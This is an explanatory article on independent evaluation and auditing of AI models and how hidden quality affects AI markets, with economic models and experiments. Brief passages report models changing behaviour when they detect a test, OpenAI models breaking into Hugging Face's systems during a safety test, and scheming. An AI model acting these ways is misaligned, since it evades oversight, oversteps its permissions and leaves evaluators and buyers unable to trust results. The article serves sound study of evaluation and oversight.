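# Independent evaluation of AI models: what it tells buyers and how it affects competition

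## Who tests AI models, and what outsiders are allowed to see

Independent evaluation of AI models means testing and auditing by people who neither make the models nor buy them. It is needed because developers, the companies or groups that train models and sell or release them, know far more about their products than the people who buy, insure or regulate them. Economists call this an information asymmetry. The practice is new. The oldest entry on the list of assessments kept by METR, a non-profit evaluator, dates from March 2023 and concerns GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. By October 2026, six METR employees had desks inside Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

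Suppose a hospital wants a model that drafts discharge letters from doctors' notes, and two developers offer one. The hospital can try both models on old notes, compare prices and read the reports that developers publish alongside their models, usually called "system cards" or "model reports". But a trial of a few hundred letters will include hardly any patients with both kidney disease and two conflicting prescriptions, and those are the letters in which an invented dose does harm. The hospital also cannot see how the safeguards work, how easily someone can get around them, what text the developer trained the model on, or which tests the developer ran but left out of the report.

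Public documents fill these gaps only in part. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures, gives it zero for explaining how it acquires training data. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological misuse, and found omissions even in these. The product can also change after purchase. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it "configuration drift" when a developer changes a filter, a hidden instruction or the routing between models. Because of such changes, the system that the hospital tried in March may not be the one that writes its letters in June.

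### Evaluations, audits and certificates

An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. One example is asking a model a thousand medical questions and counting the wrong answers. An audit checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, usually with information that the public does not have. An auditor might check whether the developer ran the medical test it describes, tested the model it sells, and then followed its own rule for deciding on release. A certificate is a published statement that a product or firm has met a standard.

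Buyers would like the certificate best because it takes a minute to read. It is also the hardest of the three to justify for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the best performance of their time. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, wrote in an early discussion of outside testing that the science was too young for evaluations to certify a system as safe. It thought evaluations could give a useful snapshot of a system's abilities and weak points.

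The value of a test depends on who runs it. The developer can examine everything, but it has a release date to meet and a product to sell. The hospital has no reason to overstate the model's performance and knows its own patients, but it sees only the finished product. A third-party evaluator, which is neither developer nor customer, could in principle have an outsider's credibility and an insider's access, but Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders often lack the access they would need to judge risk.

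Developers tend to describe the outsider's job more modestly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large developers, lists three uses "in appropriate contexts": confirming the developer's findings, adding an independent method, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. OpenAI divides its outside testing into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which specialists try the model on real tasks from their field. An outsider who reviews methods may never run a test, so when the hospital finds "externally assessed" in a sales document, it should ask what the outsider did.

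### Four kinds of access

What an evaluator can establish depends first of all on what the developer lets it touch.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer does. This is enough to prove that a fault exists, because a letter containing an invented dose is itself the evidence. It is much weaker at proving that a fault is absent. If the hospital draws 300 notes at random and finds no dangerous error, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in a hundred (the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials), and only for notes like those it drew. A random sample offers hardly any assurance against someone deliberately trying to break the safeguards.

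*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system, works whatever the model's inner design, and produces results that reflect how the system behaves in use. The last reason now looks weaker because models can notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which this awareness affected the models' behavior. An evaluator who sees only outputs has little way to tell whether a model that behaves well in a test would also do so when it isn't being observed.

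Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words or some of its internal activity while it answers. An evaluator can then see, for instance, that a model gave the right dose but came close to giving another. Much of the model stays hidden, and not all writers define gray-box access the same way.

White-box access lets an evaluator inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its internal activations, and its gradients, which show how a small change in one place alters the result. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) explains that this access allows stronger attacks, because evaluators can use gradients to find wording that will break a safeguard instead of guessing. They can also study how the model reaches an answer, and fine-tune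 it (train it a little further) to find out what it could do if it no longer refused requests. None of this shows how the company behaves, for example when a hospital reports an error.

That requires what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access: code, documentation, training data, details of deployment, and the findings of the developer's internal tests. With this access, an evaluator can answer the hospital's question about unreported tests. Documents can be wrong, though, and a file describing a safeguard is poor evidence that the safeguard works. An evaluator with both the files and the model can check one against the other.

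Developers have reasons to limit outsiders' access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Thieves can also get in through an evaluator's own computers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to public models and ran up a large bill, and in May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes that no sensitive information leaked, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

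According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025, and many had only the access any paying user gets. Models with downloadable weights are an exception, since anyone can inspect them without permission. METR lists fifteen assessments between March 2023 and September 2026. It carried out three of them with no company involvement, all on DeepSeek or Qwen models, which are Chinese and have downloadable weights.

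### How much an audit takes on trust

Readers of an audit need to know how much of it relies on the developer's unverified claims. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for this, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor has checked more of what the company told it.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with the model's written reasoning and with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself |
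| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access; samples of logs and training data; decision records; past incidents; staff interviews | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
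| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several separate audit teams | That nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the designers |

At AAL-1, an auditor can report finding no sign, in three weeks of testing, that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, an auditor can report that they repeated the company's own tests with the same result and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. An AAL-2 auditor also checks that the tested model is the one customers get, which would matter more to the hospital than most of the other checks.

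At AAL-3, auditors would check whether the company has models it has not disclosed. They would track its use of computing power closely enough to notice a large undeclared training run. At AAL-4, they would assume that the company is trying to cheat and has ample resources to do so. Its designers intend this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, and thought the top two levels possible in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders, at a rough price of a few hundred thousand to several million dollars a year. The scale is a proposal, and several of its authors work for organisations that would do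 the auditing, including METR and Apollo Research. It is still useful because it requires auditors to state what they did not check.

### Inside the developers' offices

Access changed quickly in the second half of 2026. During a safety test in July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual outside test, run on the final version shortly before release, could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. It proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as an employee.

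*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced an arrangement with METR, an independent evaluator. The fullest account of the terms comes from Dmytro Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian article whose title translates as *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"*. The METR team has company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication. It can demand redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic likens the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. That comparison is somewhat generous, since METR is there by invitation and lacks the legal powers of a bank examiner.

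OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. For six weeks, its staff may examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning, selected internal tests and safety documentation. OpenAI approves the individual staff members, decides on requests for further access, and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings. Transluce states that this is not comparable to employee-level access.

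OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics judged the company against that promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

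The Transluce pilot falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2 on the assurance scale. Its six-week length fits AAL-1, while access to safety documentation and selected internal tests fits AAL-2. METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to a full AAL-2. Neither comes close to AAL-3, where the auditor, not the company, decides where to look.

### The evaluators

The groups with the deepest access are small research organisations, most of them non-profits. METR studies how far models can act on their own and what risks follow. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly tries to get round its overseers. Transluce builds tools for examining model behaviour, and SecureBio, which also works with Anthropic, specialises in biological risk. Their teams are far smaller than the companies they examine. Apollo Research, for example, is sending six people into OpenAI for four months. METR accepts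 no payment for its assessments, but developers supply access to their models and the credits to run them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that computing costs and the pace of new releases are putting pressure on outside testers generally.

Government institutes have more money and, in Britain, many more people. The American institute, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would put the British budget near $80 million. In *‘It feels like early COVID’*, Gold counts roughly 30 staff at the American institute and three times as many at the British one.

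By November 2026 the American centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, so buyers such as hospitals do not see what it learns. It has voluntary testing agreements with the main American developers, but, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes, nobody at those companies or in the federal government is legally required to heed its findings.

Commercial testers work mostly for clients. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for the organisations that use them. The consulting firm Accenture is an evaluator for Anthropic, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is one for OpenAI. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many evaluations measure only performance and leave out, for example, how much a model's answers vary with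 the wording of the request. That is a serious omission for a hospital with two hundred doctors who all write differently.

Academics mostly work from public documents and public versions of models, as Stanford's academics did for their scorecard, so they don't need permission but see less. Accounting firms have so far mattered mainly as an example of how an outsider can read a client's confidential records and publish an opinion that strangers rely on. Brundage and colleagues find the richest lessons for AI in financial auditing, including its scandals.

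Independent evaluation affects competition in two places, the first of which is the market for models. If the hospital prefers a model that outsiders have examined, developers with a good product gain a way to prove it. They also take on a cost, which a company with billions in revenue can afford more easily than a newcomer can. Independent evaluation could therefore either weaken or strengthen the largest developers' position.

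The second is the market for evaluation. Curi describes a race to become a recognised evaluator, as some laws and agreements have begun to call for outside audits while developers still choose most of the outsiders who get access. The field is close-knit. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a hostile account, traces shared staff and funders among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. If only a few evaluators are acceptable, each has considerable power over who can sell a model as tested, but if many are, a developer can look for a lenient one.

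## How hidden quality distorts a market, and what a certificate changes

If a hospital cannot tell which AI models were developed carefully, it has no reason to pay more for them, and a developer that spent extra on safety may never recover the money. Akerlof (1970) analyzed the consequences of this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"*, with used cars as the example. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awards the Nobel prize in economics, called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

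### Akerlof's argument

After a year of driving a new car, the owner has learned whether it is good or a "lemon", the American word for a bad one, but second-hand buyers cannot tell. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the quality of the average car on sale. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car still on sale is now worse, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars keep theirs too. When good products leave a market because buyers cannot tell them from bad ones, economists call it adverse selection.

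Akerlof showed that the process can continue until no cars are left on the market. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its present owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. At a price of 2, every owner is willing to sell, but the average quality on offer is 1, and buyers will pay only 1.5 for that. At 1.5, the owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw, average quality drops to 0.75, and buyers will pay only 1.125. At any price p, the cars on offer have an average quality of p/2, which is worth only three-quarters of p to buyers, so nobody trades.

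Akerlof counted this lost trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose. He also saw that no seller fixes the problem alone, because a seller who improves quality raises the average quality by which buyers judge all sellers, and most of the reward goes to the others. Likewise, if hospitals judge AI models as a group, a developer that halves how often its model invents drug doses will see most of the reward go to its competitors.

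### The same market with an audit

Suppose half the AI models in a market are good and half are poor. A good model is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to supply, while a poor one is worth 30 and costs 20, so both are worth selling. Buyers know the proportions but not which model is which, so they pay the expected value, 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 65. That is less than the 70 it costs to supply a good model, so the developers of good models leave. Once buyers realise this, the price falls to 30 and only poor models remain.

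Now add an audit that passes 90% of good models and 20% of poor ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a passed model is good. It is the share of all models that are good and pass, divided by the share that pass:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

A model that passes the audit is therefore worth 0.82 × 100 + 0.18 × 30, or about 87, to a buyer. That is 17 more than a good model costs, so sellers offer the good models that pass. One good model in ten fails by mistake, and its seller still withdraws it because a model without a pass sells for 30. The average gain from trade is 5 per model without the audit and 18.5 with it. It would be 20 if every model found a buyer.

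So even a fairly sloppy audit can save most of the market. In the table, the share of poor models that pass rises while everything else stays the same.

| Poor models that pass | Chance that a passed model is good | What buyers offer for it | Do good models stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 100 | Yes |
| 20% | 0.82 | 87 | Yes |
| 40% | 0.69 | 78 | Yes |
| 60% | 0.60 | 72 | Yes, with 2 to spare |
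| 80% | 0.53 | 67 | No |
| 90% | 0.50 | 65 | No: a pass carries no information |

When the false-pass rate rises above 67.5%, buyers offer less than 70 for a model that passed. Sellers then withdraw their good models, and a model that passed sells for 30, like any other.

The value of a pass also depends on the share of good models in the market. If 80% of models are poor, a model that passes the original audit, which passes 90% of good models and 20% of poor ones, has only a 53% chance of being good. Buyers then offer 67 for it, and sellers withdraw their good models even though the audit is as accurate as before. Good models stay in the market if they make up at least 23% of it with this audit, or at least 57% with no audit.

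Keeping good models on sale is easier than getting developers to build them. With the original audit, a good model that passes earns its developer 17, while a poor one that passes earns 67 because it costs so little to supply. Allowing for the chance of failing, a good model earns about 15.5 on average and a poor one about 21.5, so a developer free to choose would build the poor one. In this market, where half the models are good, building a good model earns more on average only if the false-pass rate is below about 14%. That is much stricter than the 67.5% limit for keeping good models on sale. Akerlof's sellers never face this choice because their cars already exist. These figures also leave out the auditor's fee.

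### Why sellers might disclose without compulsion

In Akerlof's model, sellers cannot prove the quality of their goods. When they can, theory predicts almost the opposite outcome. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller may stay silent or be vague but may not lie, and buyers can count the apples afterwards. Buyers take a label that reads "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. They conclude that a box without a label is empty. Knowing this, the seller prints the true number, even with no competitors.

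Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who holds any number of facts about a product. The buyer treats whatever the salesman withholds as bad news, so the salesman does best to withhold nothing. In a market with many sellers, the one with the best product discloses its quality to avoid being judged as average. That lowers the average quality among the sellers still silent, so the next-best discloses too, and so on until only the worst is silent. Economists call this unravelling. In the worked example, developers of good models would show their proof and charge 100, and nobody would need an auditor with a 20% error rate or a law that demands disclosure.

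Grossman concluded that a disclosure law has no justification where disclosure is free, but he urged "extreme caution" in applying that conclusion where disclosure costs money. He also allowed that such a law seems useful when a product can go wrong in so many ways that buyers do not know what to ask. A hospital buying its first language model is nearly in that position.

Dranove and Jin's survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010) lists eight assumptions behind the result, including that quality has a single dimension, that disclosure costs nothing, and that buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. Most of the eight fit AI models poorly.

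The weakest assumption is that buyers can check what sellers tell them. In Milgrom's model, buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he called an extreme form of the idea. If buyers cannot verify that statement, a seller's silence becomes ambiguous. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, so buyers cannot tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive test.

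AI buyers face this problem of hidden quality. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld negative findings. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 101,955 reported results for 5,816 models and found that nearly all the results lacked the information needed to repeat the test. The gap was widest in results that developers reported about their own models.

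Developers can also choose which tests to show. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of many results, and found an equilibrium in which the seller always shows the best ones. The buyer correctly assumes that every hidden result is no better than the worst one shown, but still misses a good deal of information.

Much of the value of an outside evaluator comes from choosing the tests, whoever runs them. Suppose a good model does well on any given test 80% of the time and a poor one 40% of the time, independently from test to test. If an auditor picks three tests, a good model is eight times as likely as a poor one to do well on all of them (0.8³ against 0.4³). In the half-and-half market above, a model that does so is worth about 92. If the developer instead runs twenty tests and publishes its best three, more than 99% of poor models can also show three good results. The published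 scores look the same as the auditor's, but the model is worth 65, the same as if the developer had published nothing.

Buyers must also understand what they read. Dranove and Jin note that unravelling fails if buyers ignore the information, misunderstand it or think too kindly of those who stay silent, as patients may when they assume that their own hospital is above average. Comparing AI developers is hard even for specialists. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish about how well an overseer can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. All three publish something, but Anthropic defines and measures the main concepts differently, which makes it hard to compare scores between companies. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026), Erlei, Cau and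 colleagues tested Akerlof's theory on people choosing among AI systems. They add that providers can use needless complexity to obscure what they would rather not show.

A firm can earn more by withholding information about its product, even when disclosure is free and buyers understand everything. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows this for products with several attributes and buyers who want different things. Better-informed buyers may be more sensitive to price differences, and the resulting price competition can cost a high-quality firm more than it gains by disclosing its quality. AI models also have many attributes, which a hospital and a games studio rank very differently.

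### Inspection, use, and not even use

How much a buyer needs an outside evaluator depends on when, if ever, the buyer can judge quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter describe the usual classes of goods in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Buyers can judge search goods, such as clothes, by inspecting them before they pay. They can judge experience goods, such as wine, only by using them. With credence goods, they may not know even afterwards whether they got what they needed. Repairs are the standard example. A car's owner can tell that it runs again, but not whether it needed the new gearbox.

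An AI model is all of these at once. The hospital can learn a model's price, speed, supported languages and maximum document length before signing anything. After a few weeks of use, it will know how well the letters read, how often the model refuses a reasonable request, and how many corrections doctors have to make. It may never learn how many wrong doses got past the doctors, since a patient who gets worse at home could have done so anyway. Ordinary use also doesn't reveal whether the safeguards would hold against a determined attacker, or whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

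Which class a model falls into also depends on the buyer. A programmer can run the code a model writes and see it fail, although a fault that appears only in rare cases may stay hidden for years. Someone who asks the same model for legal advice may not learn of an error until a court finds it.

Even the identity of the model can be a credence quality. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider that rents out access to models can bill for Llama-3.1-405B but run the much smaller Llama-3.1-70B. Customers who see only the text cannot easily tell. *API-TAIL* (2026) focuses on a harder case, in which the provider saves money by swapping the model for only a small share of requests, leaving most answers unaffected. An auditor can also wrongly accuse an honest provider, because honest providers choose different settings for the same model and usually do not document them.

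The bill is also hard to check. Providers commonly charge by the token, a short piece of text, and *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) argues that customers cannot readily verify the number of tokens billed. The many small providers have the strongest temptation to overcharge because they have less reputation to lose.

### A market model of generative AI

*AI as a Credence Good*, a March 2026 preprint by Zhang, Li and Bao, builds these features into a model of competition. Unlike Akerlof's model, it lets firms choose their quality. It leaves out the reasoning about silence that drives unravelling. Certificates in the model are always truthful, but many buyers cannot use them.

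Two firms each decide whether to offer a basic AI model or a reliable one. Reliability is worth v to each user, but the reliable model is slower, which reduces its value to each user by ℓ. It also costs c more per user to run and requires a fixed investment F. A firm with the reliable model can then buy as much certification as it likes, at a rising cost. Finally, both firms set prices. Users may also prefer one firm for other reasons, such as their software already working with its model.

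Only a fraction λ of users understand certification, though buying more of it raises λ. Everyone notices that the reliable model is slower. On average, then, users see its advantage as

λ × v − ℓ

although everyone who uses it enjoys the full v − ℓ. If v is 30, ℓ is 3 and λ is 0.3, the reliable model is 27 better before costs, but demand responds as if it were 6 better.

The firms' choices depend on F. Both build the reliable model if the investment is cheap enough, and both stay with the basic one if it is too expensive for either to want to go first. In between, the other figures determine whether one firm serves a premium market and the other a cheap one, or whether the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Zhang and colleagues identify a range they call the quality trap, where the only stable outcome is two basic models, although society would be better off with one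 reliable model and one basic one.

With illustrative numbers, the preprint's formulas suggest that the trap can cover a wide range of F. In this example, v, ℓ and the initial λ are as above, and the reliable model costs 5 more per user to run. The remaining parameters, in the preprint's notation, are t = 10, k = 5 and ρ = 0.2. A firm facing a basic rival would buy enough certification to raise λ from 30% to 39% of users, but it would still invest only if F were below about 0.8 per user in the market. Society would gain from the investment for any F up to about 11.8. When F is between roughly 1.2 and 11.8, no firm builds the reliable model.

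Certification, liability and minimum standards act on different parts of this problem. Standard test reports and clearer labels raise λ. If 60% of users understood certification at the outset instead of 30%, the maximum a firm would invest would rise from 0.8 to about 4.7. Disclosure works the same way and has the same weakness, because documentation that most buyers cannot interpret does little to raise demand, even when it is truthful.

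Liability doesn't depend on what users understand. If a firm that offers the basic model expects to pay 5 more per user in damages, the reliable model no longer has a cost disadvantage, and the most a firm would invest rises to about 2.8. Zhang and colleagues favour liability where errors are costly and traceable and buyers are poor at checking. They concede that too much liability could keep new firms out or make models refuse reasonable requests. They also suggest reducing liability for firms that pass an audit, which would combine the two effects.

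A minimum standard bans the basic model. With these numbers, the ban is worthwhile if F is below 11, since both firms must now pay F. But the ban also takes a cheap tool away from people who only want help with a birthday speech, so Zhang and colleagues would set standards by use, with strict ones for areas such as medicine.

Zhang and colleagues' analysis is simple, and one of its assumptions looks doubtful. They assume that when both firms offer the reliable model, neither buys certification, because it would no longer set them apart. Yet a certified firm should have some advantage over an uncertified rival whose quality most users cannot see, so the conditions under which both firms choose reliability are less certain than the paper's other results. The gap between what reliability is worth and what buyers pay for it does not depend on this assumption. More competition would not necessarily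 close that gap, since firms may compete harder on price and speed, which buyers can see.

### Reputation, warranties and free trials

Sellers can also win trust in other ways. Akerlof observed that a brand lets disappointed customers punish the seller by not coming back. This works only if the seller has something to lose. Rasmusen's *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (1989) summarises the classic account by Klein and Leffler, in which sellers keep quality high because future prices exceed the cost of production and cheating would forfeit those profits. But customers can punish only the faults they notice, so reputation should make developers much more careful about clumsy letters than about rare wrong doses.

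Relying on reputation also favours companies that already have one. Akerlof warned that the institutions that arise to deal with hidden quality can lead to concentrations of power. Certificates may partly offset this. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, by Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, found that the "top rated seller" badge on eBay's British site raised demand more for sellers with short track records, in competitive markets, and where few other sellers had it. Dranove and Jin cite the common view that strong reviews in *Consumer Reports*, an American product-testing magazine, were critical to the success of Japanese carmakers in the United States in the 1970s. An unknown AI developer with a good model might benefit in the same way, although the eBay badge depends on past sales, which a newcomer to AI may not have.

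Warranties need no auditor. Grossman showed that when buyers cannot verify quality but can verify a breakdown, a promise to pay for breakdowns can take the place of proof. Suppose a developer promises a hospital £5,000 for each dangerous letter its model writes. If a good model writes one such letter in 10,000 and a poor one writes twenty, the promise costs the good model's developer 50p a letter on average and the poor model's developer £10. A developer's refusal to make the promise is therefore evidence that its model is poor.

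For a warranty to pay out, however, someone has to notice the dangerous letter and establish that the model caused the harm. Dranove and Jin report that warranties for professional services are uncommon because buyers struggle to judge the services even afterwards, and that warranties for hospital care are almost unheard of. A full warranty could also tempt the hospital to stop checking letters. And a start-up can cover large losses only up to the money it has, which gives rich developers an advantage unrelated to their models.

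Free trials let a buyer experience a product's quality before paying, and they may be all the hospital needs to judge style, speed and everyday accuracy. They are poor at finding rare faults. To rule out a rate of one dangerous letter in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the hospital would need to check about 30,000 letters and find no dangerous ones, using staff who could recognise one. A certifier can pool tests and incidents from hundreds of buyers and spread the cost of expert readers over all of them.

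Certificates are therefore most useful for qualities that buyers cannot judge for themselves, but for the same reason buyers cannot easily judge the certificate. In the worked example, they knew that the audit passed 20% of poor models. If they believe that figure but the audit actually passes 70%, they pay 87 for models worth 69 on average, and they may never discover the mistake by using the models. The auditor may have reasons to let the rate rise. Dranove and Jin describe American garages that test cars' exhaust fumes, where an inspector may pass a failing car because a reputation for easy passes brings in business. Many local motor vehicle departments respond by testing the inspectors anonymously.

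## What buyers do with evaluation results

Erlei and colleagues mainly found that people choose better AI systems when they can see even part of each system's quality, but don't hand over more of their decisions to AI. Their experiment was a small version of Akerlof's market, with AI systems in place of used cars.

### An experiment with good and poor AI systems

The researchers recruited 330 people online, and each made 30 decisions, ten for each of three questions: whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth 10p, for every right answer. After each decision they learned whether the answer was right, and a new pool of ten systems replaced the old one, so nobody could find a good system and stick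 with it.

A good system was right 90% of the time and a poor one 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score for each system, which the researchers call partial disclosure. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the poor ones, much as a model can do well on a benchmark and badly on real cases. With full disclosure, participants also saw the quality of each system's training data and could use it with the score to identify every good system. Only 30 participants had full disclosure, and for all of them nine of the ten systems were poor.

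The percentages of right answers in the table follow from the study's design. The last column shows the average gain over participants who saw only names, for a task of ten decisions worth at most 300 coins.

| Poor systems in the pool | Right answers from a system picked at random | Right answers from a system with a high score | Extra coins per task with partial disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 68% | 81% | 36.4 |
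| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | 23.8 |
| 9 of 10 | 23% | 34% | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

The gain of 36.4 coins, a little more than one extra right answer in ten, came entirely from choosing better systems. Partial disclosure cut the odds that a delegated decision went to a poor system by about 90% when three systems were poor, 60% when six were and 55% when nine were. When nine are poor, they include three of the four systems with high scores, so even someone who reads the scores perfectly will usually pick a poor one.

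The scores made no measurable difference to how often people delegated. With or without them, participants delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were poor, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. At that accuracy, someone trying to earn the most coins would always delegate when three systems were poor and never when nine were. When six were poor, the scores should have changed the best policy from never delegating to always delegating, but delegation hardly changed. People overestimated the number of poor systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates barely improved with practice.

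Participants with full disclosure could have picked a system that was right 90% of the time, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. They still earned 91.4 coins more per task than people who saw only names. Over the whole session, they earned about 147 coins less than they could have expected from always delegating, a loss of nearly a fifth. Erlei and colleagues suggest this may be due to overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI, but the experiment cannot separate these causes.

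For developers, this means good evaluation results may win customers from competitors without bringing new customers into the market. The experiment could not show how competitors would respond, because its prices were fixed and its sellers were simulated. A real seller of a poor model could cut the price, improve the model or train it to do well on the published test. The poor systems in the experiment were also unusually bad, answering 85% of yes-or-no questions wrong, far worse than guessing, so avoiding them was more useful than it would often be in practice.

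Real buyers also differ from the participants, who had little experience of the tasks and little money at stake. A hospital's buying team has more expertise and more reason to be careful. But it doesn't find out after every discharge letter whether the letter was right, and nobody can tell it exactly what share of poor models score well.

### Grades in restaurant windows

Restaurant hygiene grades provide evidence from a market where sellers could respond to the results. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera film of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began giving every restaurant it inspected a card showing an A for 90 to 100 points, a B for 80 to 89 or a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing the score itself. Some cities required restaurants to display the card immediately, while others at first let owners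 choose. Inspectors had already scored restaurants for years, so economists could see what changed when customers got the results.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) studied the inspection scores and tax records of 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Where restaurants had to display their cards, revenue rose by 5.7% for those with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so the gain for an A was nearly $15,000.

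Restaurants also responded to the cards, which Jin and Leslie estimate raised scores by 4.4 points where display was mandatory and 3.25 where it was voluntary. The average score rose much more, from about 75 at the start of 1996 to about 90 at the end of 1998, but roughly 8 points of that rise came from a change in the scoring rules in July 1997. Someone comparing AI models across two versions of a benchmark can likewise mistake a change in the test for a difference between the models.

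Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Jin and Leslie checked hospital records to find out which, and concluded that the cards reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) showed in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that this result does not hold with better data and methods. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California in the years before the cards were introduced. Ho and colleagues explained in an earlier version of the paper that illness then fell across the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading.

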